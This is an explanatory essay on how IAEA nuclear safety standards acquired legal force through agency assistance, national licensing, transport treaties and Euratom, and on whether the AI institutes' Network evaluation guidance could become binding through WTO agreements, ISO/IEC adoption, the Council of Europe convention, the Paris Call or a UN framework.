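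Most of the detailed nuclear safety standards are still advisory under international law. When one of them does bind a reactor operator or a shipping company, it is usually because a national regulator, a transport code or an aid agreement requires it.

Part of the confusion arises because the IAEA has two main jobs. It carries out safeguards, which are inspections to check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, and treaties require most states to accept them. It also sets safety standards for preventing accidents and limiting radiation. The IAEA inspectors who appear in the news, in Iran for example, work on safeguards and cannot order a power station to replace a faulty pump.

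### The Statute binds those who accept help

The IAEA's founding treaty, its Statute, opened for signature in October 1956 and took effect in July 1957. Article III.A.6 authorises the agency to set safety standards and to "provide for the application of these standards to its own operations". The standards also apply to operations that use materials, services, equipment, facilities or information from the agency. A state can ask the agency to apply them to its other nuclear activities, but it does not have to.

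Suppose a state wants help with a research reactor. Under Articles XI and XII of the Statute, the standards bind it through a contract:

1. Before approving the project, the agency's Board of Governors considers whether the proposed health and safety standards are adequate.
2. The state signs a project agreement, and the agency may "require the observance of any health and safety measures" it prescribes.
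3. Agency inspectors can check compliance and have access "at all times" to the places, data and people concerned.
4. If the state breaks the terms and does not correct this within a reasonable time, the agency may end its assistance and take back the materials and equipment.

A state that leaves the agency must still honour the agreement. This route to legal force was quick, since the Board adopted the health and safety measures for such projects in 1960, less than three years after the Statute took effect.

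The agreement also covers only the research reactor, not the power plants that the same state built without help. A country with its own uranium and engineers never needs to sign such an agreement.

For everything else, the standards are not legally binding, and states may adopt them "at their own discretion", according to *IAEA Technical Standards Setting* (Tonhauser, 2009). Tonhauser was then head of the agency's nuclear and treaty law section.

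### How the agency writes and ranks its standards

The standards come in three ranks. The rules on backup electricity, which keeps a reactor's cooling system running when the outside grid fails, show the difference:

| Rank | Who approves it | Typical verb | What it covers on backup electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Fundamentals | Board of Governors | "must" | Nothing specific, only a general duty to make all practical efforts to prevent accidents |
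| Safety Requirements | Board of Governors | "shall" | A plant needs an emergency power supply |
| Safety Guides | Director General | "should" | How to design and test that supply |

In the nuclear safety standards, "shall" marks what a national regulator would have to require if it chose to adopt the text, but it does not oblige a state to do anything. The Network's best practice document most resembles a Safety Guide.

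Committees of experts draft the standards by consensus. According to Tonhauser, the head of the agency or a deputy originally picked the members for their technical competence. The agency later invited every member state to nominate members, hoping more states would then follow the standards. Lawyers took no part. By 2009 the agency had developed more than 200 safety standards this way.

Consensus can be slow even on general principles. In 1995 the Board asked the agency's staff to consider merging three sets of Fundamentals into one. The staff began holding drafting meetings in 2000, according to the IAEA, and the merged text came out in 2006.

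### National licensing: Canada

Regulating safety is a national responsibility, according to the IAEA's *Safety regulations*. The standards therefore become binding on the companies that run reactors mainly through national licensing.

In Canada, section 26 of the Nuclear Safety and Control Act, in force since May 2000, bars anyone from building or operating a reactor "except in accordance with a licence". The act does not name the IAEA's standards. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, which grants the licences, brought them in through a document of its own:

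1. In 2000 the IAEA published a new edition of its requirements for the design of nuclear power plants.
2. In 2008 the commission published RD-337, a design document for new plants. It adopted the principles of the IAEA's text and adapted them to Canadian practice.
3. A company that wants to build a plant has to show that its design meets the commission's document, or that an alternative is at least as safe.
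4. Once the commission has granted the licence, breaking one of its conditions is an offence. The maximum penalty is a fine of C$1 million and five years in prison.

If a licence required two working emergency generators and the operator left one broken for a year, the operator would have breached its licence, and a prosecutor would not need to mention the IAEA.

A new edition of an IAEA standard does not change a Canadian operator's duties until the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission revises its own document. The IAEA replaced its design requirements in 2012, and the commission published an updated document in 2014. This compromise between a static and a dynamic reference kept Canadian rules reasonably current without letting an international committee write them.

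The commission could do this only because the law already required a licence. Canada belongs to the Network but has no comparable licensing law for AI, so no Canadian official could do the same with the Network's document.

### Transport: the closest fit to the common account

The agency's transport regulations, first published in 1961, did become binding through treaties. They set tests for packages that hold radioactive material. A container for spent reactor fuel, for example, must survive a nine-metre drop onto an unyielding surface and then 30 minutes in a fire at 800°C. A regulator can check a test report against those numbers.

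The United Nations copies the IAEA's rules into its model regulations on dangerous goods, which are themselves only recommendations. As Tonhauser explains, they also serve as the authoritative standard for international codes on each kind of transport. Those codes get their force from other treaties:

- **Air:** The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) has detailed instructions on dangerous goods. Since January 1984, Annex 18 to the aviation treaty has required states to "take the necessary measures to achieve compliance" with them.
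- **Sea:** Since January 2004, the main treaty on safety at sea has required ships to follow "the relevant provisions of the IMDG Code", the maritime rulebook for dangerous goods.
- **Road:** A European agreement known as ADR, in force since 1968, allows international transport of dangerous goods "subject to compliance with" its annexes. Similar regulations cover rail.

States enforce the transport codes against airlines, shipping companies and hauliers through national law. The codes copy the IAEA's text, so a new edition binds these companies only after the bodies that issue the codes adopt it. The IAEA's 2018 edition took about two and a half years to reach the road agreement, in January 2021.

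Governments had a practical reason to agree here. A container may cross several borders on one journey, and exporters would struggle if each country demanded a different fire test. A power plant stays in one place, so its government is under less pressure to use the same rules as neighbouring countries.

### The Euratom directives

The European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom), which has the same member states as the EU, makes binding law on nuclear matters. It issued its first directive on basic safety standards for radiation in February 1959, before the IAEA published its own basic standards in 1962, so Euratom's radiation rules did not begin as IAEA standards turned into law.

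Both drew on the recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection, a private scientific body that radiologists founded in 1928. Its advice was voluntary, but Euratom made it binding. The current directive, 2013/59/Euratom, follows the commission's 2007 recommendations and sets the normal limit for workers at "20 mSv in any single year" (mSv stands for millisievert, a unit of radiation dose). Member states had until February 2018 to put the directive into national law, so the advice took more than ten years to bind employers across the EU. If a state fails to put the directive into law, the European Commission can take it to the Court of Justice, which can impose financial penalties.

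Euratom legislated on the safety of power plants much later. Directive 2009/71/Euratom requires each member state to have a licensing system and a competent regulator. Its preamble refers to the IAEA's fundamental principles, but the directive does not make the IAEA's detailed requirements or guides binding.

After the 2011 Fukushima accident, Directive 2014/87/Euratom added a safety objective. National rules must require plants to be designed "with the objective of preventing accidents" and of avoiding large or early releases of radiation if an accident happens. The objective applies in full to plants first licensed for construction after 14 August 2014. For older plants, it serves as a reference for reasonably practicable improvements.

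### What the 1994 convention made binding

States adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety on 17 June 1994. It took effect on 24 October 1996 and had 77 parties by early 2015, according to the IAEA's *Parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety to Start Diplomatic Conference* (2015).

The preamble to the IAEA's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994) commits the parties to the application of fundamental principles "rather than of detailed safety standards". It says only that international safety guidelines "can provide guidance".

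The convention did turn general principles into legal duties for states:

- Article 6 requires a safety review of existing plants and all reasonably practicable improvements. If a state cannot upgrade a plant, it should plan to shut it down as soon as practically possible.
- Article 7 requires national safety rules, inspections and a ban on operating without a licence.
- Article 8 requires an "effective separation" between the regulator and any body that promotes nuclear energy.
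- Article 14 requires safety assessments before construction and throughout a plant's life.
- Article 18 requires "several reliable levels and methods of protection" against a release of radiation.

Many of these duties leave the state to decide what counts as "appropriate steps". Article 15 requires doses to stay within "prescribed national dose limits", so each state's own law sets the number. A plant with no backup electricity would almost certainly breach Article 18, but the article does not specify how many generators a plant needs or where to put them. Placement mattered at Fukushima Daiichi, where the tsunami flooded most of the emergency generators and three reactors melted down.

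The convention relies on peer review instead of enforcement. At least every three years, each state submits a report on how it has carried out its duties, and the other parties discuss it at a review meeting. The debates are confidential, but the parties publish an agreed summary. If two states disagree about what the convention requires, they consult each other at a meeting. The convention sets no fines, and no inspectors check whether the reports are true.

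Japan's experience suggests that peer review can leave even a binding duty unmet. Japan was a party from the start, but its nuclear safety agency belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, which is hard to reconcile with Article 8's requirement to separate regulation from promotion. The parties held four review meetings between 1999 and 2008, but Japan did not create a separate regulator until 2012, the year after the Fukushima accident. Because the review debates are confidential, outsiders cannot tell how hard other governments pressed Japan to create one.

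Jankowitsch and Flakus, two IAEA staff members, described the convention's approach as comparable "to some extent" to agreements on air and sea safety. ICAO's civil aviation standards, however, have always rested on a treaty, the Chicago Convention of 1944, which created the organisation. A state that does not follow an ICAO standard must notify the organisation of the difference, but states have no such general duty when they do not follow an IAEA safety standard.

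Some people at the IAEA saw an advantage in leaving standards voluntary. Tonhauser argued that states sometimes follow non-binding texts better than treaties. In about six years, 94 states made a political commitment to follow a 2003 code of conduct on radioactive sources, while only ten joined the Convention on Nuclear Safety in that time. This shows that governments sign up more readily when they can change their minds later. But the comparison is unfair to the convention, because most countries with nuclear plants had joined it before 2003, and it measures how many states made promises rather than whether equipment became safer.

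### How a treaty amendment became the Vienna Declaration

In December 2013 Switzerland proposed adding a paragraph to Article 18 of the convention. The following spring, two thirds of the parties voting at a review meeting agreed to hold a diplomatic conference on the proposal. A working group under Rafael Grossi, then Argentina's ambassador in Vienna, met eight times to prepare for the conference.

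The conference lasted one day, 9 February 2015. The parties decided that they could not reach consensus on the amendment and adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety instead. The IAEA's *Summary Report* (2015) contains both texts:

| | Swiss amendment | Vienna Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Treaty duty for states that ratified it | Political commitment |
| New plants | "shall be designed and constructed with the objectives of" preventing accidents and avoiding long-term contamination outside the plant | A similar objective, as a principle to guide states "as appropriate" |
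| Existing plants | The same objectives "shall also be applied" | Regular safety assessments, and improvements that are "reasonably practicable or achievable" |
| IAEA standards | Not mentioned | National rules "are to take into account" the relevant ones |

The amendment would not have made the IAEA's standards binding even if it had passed, because only the non-binding text referred to them.

The United States and Russia opposed the amendment. Bloomberg's *Swiss Abandon Nuclear-Safety Push Amid U.S.-Russian Opposition* reports that their officials thought it would be divisive to impose EU standards everywhere. Many governments also feared the cost of refitting old reactors, as more than half of the world's 438 reactors were at least 30 years old. Hans Wanner, head of the Swiss nuclear regulator, also said some countries could hardly have ratified a changed convention, according to Reuters'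 *U.S. derails amendment to toughen nuclear safety pact* (2015).

Switzerland could have tried to force a vote. The convention allows a conference to adopt an amendment by a two-thirds majority of all parties, which meant 52 of the 77. But the amendment would have taken effect only after three quarters of the parties, or 58, had ratified it, and it would have bound only those that ratified it. Grossi warned of a "two tiered, two speed" system. Without the US and Russia, the amendment would not have applied to many of the reactors it was meant to improve.

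In a statement quoted by Bloomberg, Wanner said that "the goal of improving nuclear safety worldwide wasn't achieved", but in his agency ENSI's announcement, *International community adopts Swiss idea for improving nuclear power plant safety*, he calls the outcome "a success for nuclear safety worldwide". The first verdict fits the legal result better, since no state took on a new treaty duty. The second has some support. The German Environment Ministry points out that the declaration commits states to report on how their national rules reflect the principles, and other governments can then ask about those rules at review meetings.

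EU members already had stronger rules, because the 2014 directive had made a similar objective legally binding seven months earlier. Euratom could adopt the directive without American or Russian consent, and a court could enforce it.

### Chernobyl and the time it took

The Chernobyl disaster of April 1986 gave governments a reason to accept treaty duties on safety. Within five months they had adopted two conventions. One requires states to notify others of an accident that could affect them, and the other sets up a system of mutual assistance. Neither required changes to any reactor. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, which deals with how states regulate their plants, was adopted eight years after the disaster and took effect two years later.

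The IAEA had published detailed standards for power plants in the 1970s, which states could have made compulsory after Chernobyl. Instead, they chose to bind themselves to general principles and keep the details under national control.

| Route | Who must follow the text | Consequence of ignoring it | Later versions | Time from guidance to legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency assistance | States that receive help, for the assisted operation | Loss of the assistance and materials | As the agreement provides | Under three years from the Statute's entry into force |
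| Licensing in Canada | Companies that want to build or run a new plant | No licence, or a criminal penalty for breaking one | Once the regulator revises its own document | Eight years for the 2000 edition |
| Air transport code | Airlines and shippers, through national law | Penalties under national law | After other bodies have copied them | 23 years |
| Sea transport code | Shipping companies and shippers, through national law | Penalties under national law | After other bodies have copied them | 43 years |
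| Euratom radiation limits | Member states, and employers through national law | Court action against the state, national penalties for employers | Through a new directive | Over ten years for the scientific commission's 2007 advice |
| Convention on Nuclear Safety | Nobody | Questions from other governments | Remain advisory | Never |

The figures for air and sea overstate the delay somewhat, because many countries had put the transport rules into national law before the treaties required it.

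### Whether AI institutes could follow the same path

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many discuss an "IAEA for AI", mostly meaning a body that would monitor compliance with international rules, much as IAEA safeguards do. Newer works consider domestic safety regulation, such as requiring developers to show that a risk stays below a set threshold. Hatz finds these works "quite optimistic" that AI regulation can build on proven methods. They are more relevant to institutes' guidance because the IAEA's standards usually became binding on plant operators through national licensing.

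*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) argues in detail for building an international AI agency out of the Network. If institutes agreed on the best way to run a type of evaluation and put it into "their domestic regulatory regimes", that would be a standard. Belfield compares this with IAEA safeguards for nuclear safety. The comparison confuses the agency's safeguards work with its safety work, but the method is the one Canada used. Most institutes, however, have no regulatory regime to put the practice into. The EU's AI Office is the main exception among the Network's members.

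The Network also lacks a founding treaty. The IAEA's Statute gave it the power to set standards, a board that could approve them and a class of operations to which they applied immediately. The Network has ten members, whereas the IAEA had 178 when Belfield wrote, including the United States, Russia and China. This broad membership gave regulators almost everywhere a say in the safety standards, though it did not make the standards binding. Countries outside the Network have less reason to adopt its texts, because they had no part in writing them.

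Belfield replies that the IAEA also began modestly. Its early safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and the first full-scale nuclear plants were still under construction when it was founded. This is a fair answer to anyone who compares today's Network with today's IAEA, but the legal difference remains because the IAEA had a treaty before it issued its first standard.

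The IAEA could also withhold something that states wanted, whereas the UK's AI institute depends on developers' goodwill. Belfield suggests using advanced AI chips as the incentive, allowing only countries with a certified regulatory regime to import them. That could influence countries that buy chips abroad, but it would put little pressure on the United States, where many of the leading developers are based and whose government would have to help run the scheme.

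The two sides also disagree about how visible the technology is. Belfield argues that frontier AI is in one respect easier to oversee than nuclear material, because only five to ten large companies matter and many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three suppliers. This argument assumes that the most capable models will keep needing enormous computing power, and Belfield concedes that it would be much weaker if better algorithms changed that. A trained model is also easy to copy, and once its developer has released the weights, nobody can count the copies the way an inspector can count a country's reactors.

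Critics add that governments do not agree about the danger. Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023) argues that nuclear weapons posed a "known, quantifiable" risk from early on, and that fear of nuclear war was a main reason for founding the IAEA. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?*, notes that experts still disagree about whether, when and how threats from advanced AI might appear. Belfield answers that testing by institutes will supply the missing evidence.

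The critics' point is stronger for weapons inspections than for safety standards. States accepted the 1994 convention because of a power plant accident, and by then engineers had decades of experience with reactors and broadly agreed on how to protect them. AI evaluators have much less experience and agreement, so a regulator that copied the Network's document into a licence today might require methods that evaluators will soon abandon.

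Wasil also shows that even binding rules may go unenforced. The IAEA can report a state to the UN Security Council for breaking its safeguards obligations, but the agency cannot punish the state. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) adds that powers with a veto on the council can block action against their allies. An AI agency with inspectors would face the same problem if one of those powers, or a country it protected, broke the rules.

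AI's faster pace of change may be the hardest difference to overcome. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the nuclear non-proliferation system took decades to build, while progress in AI pressures governments to act faster. Slow rulemaking is less of a problem for reactors, because a plant may run for 40 years or more. After its eight-year wait, Canada's regulator still had a useful text for plants that would operate past mid-century. An AI regulator that took eight years to adopt the Network's July 2026 document would finish in 2034. Even the convention's three-year review cycle could be too slow, since a developer might release a model just after one meeting and withdraw it before the next.

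## Trade agreements and AI treaties that could refer to the guidance

The nuclear conventions left the IAEA's detailed safety standards advisory, but trade law has given international food standards more legal weight. Countries don't have to adopt these standards, but since 1995 a government with stricter food rules has had to be ready to justify them at the World Trade Organization (WTO). A similar agreement already covers technical rules for other products, and it could one day give guidance on testing AI the same weight. An AI treaty could also refer to the guidance directly, but none does yet.

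### How food standards became a benchmark for national law

The Codex Alimentarius Commission, a joint body of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and World Health Organization, writes standards such as how much pesticide may remain on fruit. It first met in 1963, and for three decades governments were free to ignore its standards.

That changed on 1 January 1995, when the WTO's *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures* took effect. The agreement covers rules that protect people, animals and plants from unsafe food, diseases and pests, and for food safety it names Codex as the source of international standards. Article 3 then connects those standards to national law:

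- Under Article 3.1, members "shall base" their measures on international standards where these exist, unless the agreement allows otherwise.
- Under Article 3.2, a measure that conforms to the standards enjoys a presumption that it complies with the agreement.
- Under Article 3.3, a member may choose a higher level of protection if it has a scientific justification or has followed the agreement's rules on assessing risk.

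Article 3.2 of the World Trade Organization's SPS Agreement, which covers food safety and animal and plant health, gives governments a presumption of conformity like the one some product laws give companies. If a country's food safety rules conform to the international Codex standards, they are presumed to comply with the agreement, so a complaint against them is unlikely to succeed. A country that sets stricter rules needs scientific evidence to justify them.

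*EC–Hormones* (1998) tested how much evidence a WTO member needs to set food-safety rules stricter than international standards. The European Community, the EU's predecessor in trade matters, had banned beef from cattle treated with six growth hormones. In July 1995, Codex voted 33 to 29, with seven abstentions, to adopt standards for five of them that treated the residues as safe if farmers used the hormones properly. The US and Canada then complained to the WTO.

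The WTO's Appellate Body, which heard appeals in trade disputes, rejected part of the complaining countries' case. A lower panel had read "base on" as if it meant "conform to", and the Appellate Body held that this would turn voluntary standards into binding ones. It also held that the European Community had a right to aim for more protection than the Codex standards provided, and that the complaining countries had to make the initial case against the ban.

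But the ban had to rest on a risk assessment, and the Community did not have a suitable one. Its studies showed that the hormones could cause cancer in general. They did not examine the risk the ban was meant to prevent, which came from residues in meat when farmers used the hormones to promote growth. The Community also argued that farmers might misuse the hormones, but had not assessed how likely that was.

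The EU lost the WTO dispute over its ban on hormone-treated beef but kept the ban. In 1999, WTO arbitrators let the US impose extra tariffs on $116.8 million of European trade a year and Canada on C$11.3 million. The US and the EU settled their part of the dispute in 2009 with an import quota for beef from untreated cattle.

A booklet by FAO and WTO says the trade agreements strongly encourage governments to harmonise their rules. That is milder than the words "shall base", but it fairly summarises the law after *EC–Hormones*. The agreement does not require a country to regulate hormones, and it puts no duty on farmers. National rules can be judged against a new Codex standard as soon as the commission adopts it, even if the rules are older. This gives governments a reason to fight over drafts that they might once have let pass, as the close vote on hormones suggests.

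### The agreement that could apply to AI

The relevant treaty for AI models is the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT), also in force since 1995. It covers compulsory rules about product characteristics, known as technical regulations. It names no particular standards body. Under Article 2.4, a government that needs such a regulation must use relevant international standards as a basis for it, including those whose "completion is imminent", unless they would be "ineffective or inappropriate" for its purpose. Under Article 2.5, a regulation that has a legitimate aim such as safety and follows an international standard is presumed not to obstruct trade unnecessarily, but other countries can rebut this presumption.

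In *EC–Sardines* (2002), for example, Peru challenged a 1989 European regulation that reserved the name "sardines" for one species, found mainly in European waters. Peru exported a different species and argued that the Community should have used a 1978 Codex standard, which let companies sell that and other species under names such as "Pacific sardines". The Appellate Body required Peru to prove that the standard would achieve the regulation's aims, such as not misleading shoppers. Peru succeeded, partly because the evidence did not show that most European consumers understood "sardines" to mean only the European fish. The Community then changed its rule.

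For the Network, Article 5.4 may matter more than Article 2.4. It covers how governments check whether products meet their requirements, and it requires central governments to use relevant guides or recommendations from "international standardizing bodies". The Network's document is a set of recommendations on testing, so it would qualify if the Network were such a body. However, Article 5.4 applies only where a product must meet a requirement. The Network has not agreed on any thresholds, so a country would first have to set its own.

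### Why a ten-member Network does not qualify

The leading case on what counts as an international standardising body is *US–Tuna II* (2012). The US restricted the label "dolphin-safe" according to how and where boats caught the tuna. Mexico argued that the US should have used the looser definition in the Agreement on the International Dolphin Conservation Program. Crowley and Howse's *Tuna–Dolphin II* describes that agreement as a regional intergovernmental regime. The Appellate Body treated the American rules as a technical regulation even though companies could sell tuna without the label.

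In *United States* (2012), the WTO's Appellate Body asked several questions about the dolphin programme that can also be asked about the Network.

1. **Does it carry out standardisation?** A body may qualify after issuing a single standard, even if it mainly does other things, as the legal commentary *Tuna* (2012) points out. The Network has issued one best practice document, written for repeated use, so it could pass.
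2. **Do others recognise this work?** The Network's own members obviously do, and some other governments have endorsed its role in making evaluations comparable. A complaining country could still reply that they see it as a forum for researchers and not as a source of standards.
3. **Is membership open to all WTO members?** The dolphin programme failed here. A country could join only if the existing parties agreed by consensus to invite it. Mexico called the invitation a formality but could not prove it. The Network has ten members, the WTO has 166, and the Network does not appear to give other countries a right to join.
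4. **Does it follow the WTO's principles for writing international standards?** A WTO committee agreed on six in 2000: transparency, openness, impartiality and consensus, effectiveness and relevance, coherence, and attention to developing countries. The Network reached consensus among its members and published the result free of charge. But outsiders had no formal part in the drafting, and Kenya is the only African member.

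Under present law, the Network's document is probably not an international standard or recommendation under the TBT agreement, so a government can ignore it without giving the WTO a reason. An EU harmonised standard would not qualify either, because the European standards bodies are regional.

The Network could change this by letting any WTO member join on request, but it would then lose some of the speed that Fort saw as the advantage of a small club.

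### Whether a model is a product

Even a perfect international standard would help only if AI models fell under the TBT agreement, which covers goods. A robot vacuum cleaner with a language model inside and a medical scanner that uses AI to read images are plainly goods. In 2021, the EU notified its draft AI Act to the WTO's TBT committee, which let other countries comment on it as a possible technical regulation. But governments often notify drafts just to be safe, so the notification does not prove that every system under the act is a good.

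Most people use frontier models over the internet, and the model itself stays on the developer's servers. That looks more like a service, and services fall under a different WTO treaty, the General Agreement on Trade in Services, which has weaker rules on standards. Governments have no general duty to base their rules on international standards, but in some disputes over licensing and technical standards, WTO judges must take account of the international standards that the regulating country applies. Under a footnote, only standards from organisations open to all WTO members count, so the Network would not qualify under this treaty either.

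Downloadable weights are harder to classify. Software imported on a disk is a good, but WTO members have argued since the 1990s about whether the same software counts as a good when downloaded.

The TBT agreement would therefore apply to AI mostly through the physical products that contain it. But the risks that governments most want to test for, such as a chatbot helping someone break into a network, come from models that people mainly use online.

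### What adoption by ISO and IEC would change

Fort's proposal that institutes contribute their knowledge to formal standards would solve the membership problem. National standards bodies from any country can apply to join ISO, and WTO judges would have little difficulty accepting ISO and IEC as international standardising bodies. If their joint committee on AI adopted the Network's advice, governments that regulate AI products would have to base their rules on that advice or be ready to defend a different approach.

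ISO normally allows up to three years to develop a standard. The joint ISO/IEC committee for information technology has a shortcut, in which an approved organisation submits a finished specification and national bodies vote on it. On either path, countries outside the Network, including China, would have a say. They might improve the text or weaken it, so the version that gained force in trade law might differ from the one the institutes wrote.

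Suppose ISO and IEC adopt the Network's advice unchanged in 2028. A country then bans home robots unless the language model inside gives dangerous answers to fewer than 1% of test questions. Against the advice, that country's government laboratory tunes its prompts on the same questions used to calculate the score. A country that exports robots complains to the WTO.

The exporting country cannot use the standard against the 1% limit, because the Network's text sets no limits. It can challenge the laboratory's method under Article 5.4. The importing country might answer that the advice applies only "where possible". It might also argue that the advice is inappropriate for reasons such as national security or public health, which Article 5.4 allows if the country explains its reasons on request. If the importing country lost, it would have to change the test or risk tariffs on its own exports.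 The robot maker would get no damages, and no developer would have a new duty.

The example also shows a risk to safety. WTO rules put pressure on countries that regulate AI but do not require any country to regulate it. A weak international standard could therefore make stricter national rules harder to justify, much as the Codex standards did for the European ban on hormones. A government may legally keep stricter rules if it has a proper risk assessment, but the evidence on frontier AI is thin, and a regulator acting early may not have enough to support one.

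### The WTO's missing judges

Enforcement has weakened since these cases. The US has blocked new appointments to the Appellate Body, which has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019. Panels still issue rulings, but a country that loses can appeal to a body with no members, and the ruling then has no binding effect. The US did this in January 2023 after losing cases about its steel and aluminium tariffs.

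Some members have agreed to use arbitration for appeals instead. Among the Network's members, Australia, Canada, the EU (with France), Japan, Singapore and the UK take part, while Kenya, South Korea and the US do not appear to. China also takes part. A dispute between Japan and the EU over AI products could therefore end in a binding decision, while the US could avoid one.

Trade partners can also write their own rules. The Digital Economy Partnership Agreement, which Chile, New Zealand and Singapore signed in 2020 and South Korea later joined, requires its parties to "endeavour" to promote frameworks for safe AI and to consider internationally recognised principles. A short amendment could add the Network's guidance to those principles, and the WTO's definition of an international body would not prevent this. But the parties would only have to endeavour to consider the guidance, which is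 about the weakest obligation a reference clause can create.

### The Council of Europe convention and HUDERIA

The most advanced treaty on AI comes from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law opened for signature on 5 September 2024. More than a dozen states and the EU have signed it, including the UK, the US, Canada and Japan. Signing alone does not bind a state to carry out the treaty. The convention takes effect about three months after five signatories ratify it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. It does not appear to have enough ratifications yet.

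Article 16 requires each party to have measures for identifying, assessing, preventing and mitigating the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These measures must include monitoring and documentation. Where appropriate, they must also require testing before an AI system's first use and again after significant changes. The article does not specify how to test.

The Network's document could help fill that gap, but the convention would not apply uniformly to frontier developers. It applies fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each party can either apply the convention's duties or choose "other appropriate measures". Parties also do not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security interests. Like the Convention on Nuclear Safety, it relies on reports and meetings of the parties for supervision.

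The drafters had a chance to make a method of assessment binding and chose not to. In November 2024, the committee that had negotiated the convention adopted HUDERIA, a method for assessing an AI system's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It has four parts:

- an analysis of the context in which people will use the system, to decide whether it needs a full assessment
- consultation with the people it may affect
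- an assessment of how serious, widespread, reversible and likely the harms are
- a plan to reduce them

HUDERIA is explicitly not legally binding. A party to the convention may adopt it, adapt part of it or use another method, as long as it meets its duties under the treaty. A government could also use the Network's advice voluntarily, for instance to produce sound test results for HUDERIA's third part, and mention both HUDERIA and the advice in its report to the other parties. The parties probably would not give more force to a text from ten governments, several of which are outside the Council of Europe, when HUDERIA remained optional even though the treaty's own drafters wrote it.

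### The Paris Call names the Network

Governments gave the Network a more prominent place in the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026. The signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with shared technical standards and methods (Government of the Netherlands, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). They recognise the role that the Network "can play in making evaluation methods and results more comparable" across regions. The text does not mention the best practice document or require anyone to follow it.

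A later sentence could have more effect on guidance, although it does not name the Network. In it, the signatories commit to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards established or recognized by competent national authorities". If the British government formally recognised the Network's document as such a standard, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, which all signed, would have promised to comply with it. They could reasonably object that a document about measurement is not a safety standard. But the commitment could cover any later text that an authority recognised, including one with thresholds.

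The Paris Call is a political declaration, so nobody can sue a company simply for breaking it. A company that advertised its compliance and then ignored the standard might face a claim for deceptive practices in the US. The other commitments give developers more discretion. Developers support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practices. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the French group CeSIA complains that the call lacks enforcement power.

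The list of supporters has grown, but it has large gaps. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six governments on the day of signing, and the Dutch version a day later listed nine. Of these, Canada, France, Japan and the UK belong to the Network in their own right. The US, Google and Meta were not on the Dutch list.

allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that, in a video message on 23 November, President Emmanuel Macron of France said 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the declaration. He argued that agreeing to its principles should be a condition of access to markets, which would turn a voluntary declaration into something close to a licence. A country that imposed this condition would have to defend it under trade law, at least for physical products.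 Its case would be stronger if the condition were based on an ISO/IEC standard rather than on a declaration that most WTO members have not signed.

### The UN appeal

At the close of an AI safety summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, where Macron spoke, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on member states to start discussing a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. He wanted them to develop it within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). allAfrica reports that the framework would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and independent evaluation of advanced models.

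Guterres asked for much of what AI institutes and the Network produce, though he does not appear to have mentioned either of them or the Network's guidance. EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that he wanted comparable evaluations, common terminology and more national capacity to test AI in local settings. The next day he told the Security Council that states should agree on "common methods to evaluate and verify risks", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). The bodies he named for this work were the UN's own Global Dialogue on AI Governance and scientific panel.

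The UN has the broad membership that the Network lacks. Guterres said that 111 countries at the Global Dialogue in July had never before taken part in a discussion on AI. If a UN body open to every state adopted the Network's methods, those methods might qualify as international standards under WTO rules, as Codex standards do.

A year is very little time for so many governments to reach an agreement. Guterres also leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to decide how hard to push for one. Even if states meet the deadline, they may well produce a political framework rather than a treaty, since Guterres asked them to begin discussions and did not propose treaty text.

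| Route | Who must follow the text | Consequence of ignoring it | Later versions | Time from guidance to legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex under WTO rules | Governments that regulate food, unless they can justify a different rule | A WTO case, and possibly tariffs | Count once Codex adopts them | 32 years from Codex's first meeting, but immediate for new standards |
| Network guidance under the TBT agreement | Nobody | Nothing | Remain advisory | Not under its present membership |
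| The same guidance as an ISO/IEC standard | Governments that regulate AI products, with exceptions | A WTO case, if the loser accepts the ruling | Count once ISO and IEC adopt them | Probably one to three years |
| HUDERIA | Nobody | Nothing directly | Remain advisory | None planned |
| Paris Call | Signatories, as a political promise, if an authority recognises the text | Criticism, and perhaps loss of market access if Macron's idea succeeds | Count once an authority recognises them | No legal force by itself |

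### The case for a treaty that names the guidance

A group of states could avoid the WTO's membership test by writing their own treaty that cites the Network's document. The Network's members could join first and then let other states join.

The document's focus on methods would help, because governments that disagree about which models are too dangerous to release can still agree that evaluators should keep full logs. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, has used this approach for chemicals since 1981. A binding decision requires its members to accept safety data from one another's laboratories if the laboratories followed the OECD's test guidelines and its principles of good laboratory practice. Each country still decides which chemicals to ban. A company that ignores the guidelines may have to repeat expensive studies in every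 country where it wants to sell, although the guidelines create no general duty to test.

Countries could likewise agree in an AI treaty to accept each other's evaluations. A developer whose model had been properly tested in Singapore would not have to repeat the test in London or Tokyo, and the institutes would save scarce staff time. The incentive to join would be small at first, because few countries require such tests, but it would grow as more countries made them mandatory. The treaty would also reduce the fear that strict testing at home gives foreign rivals an advantage.

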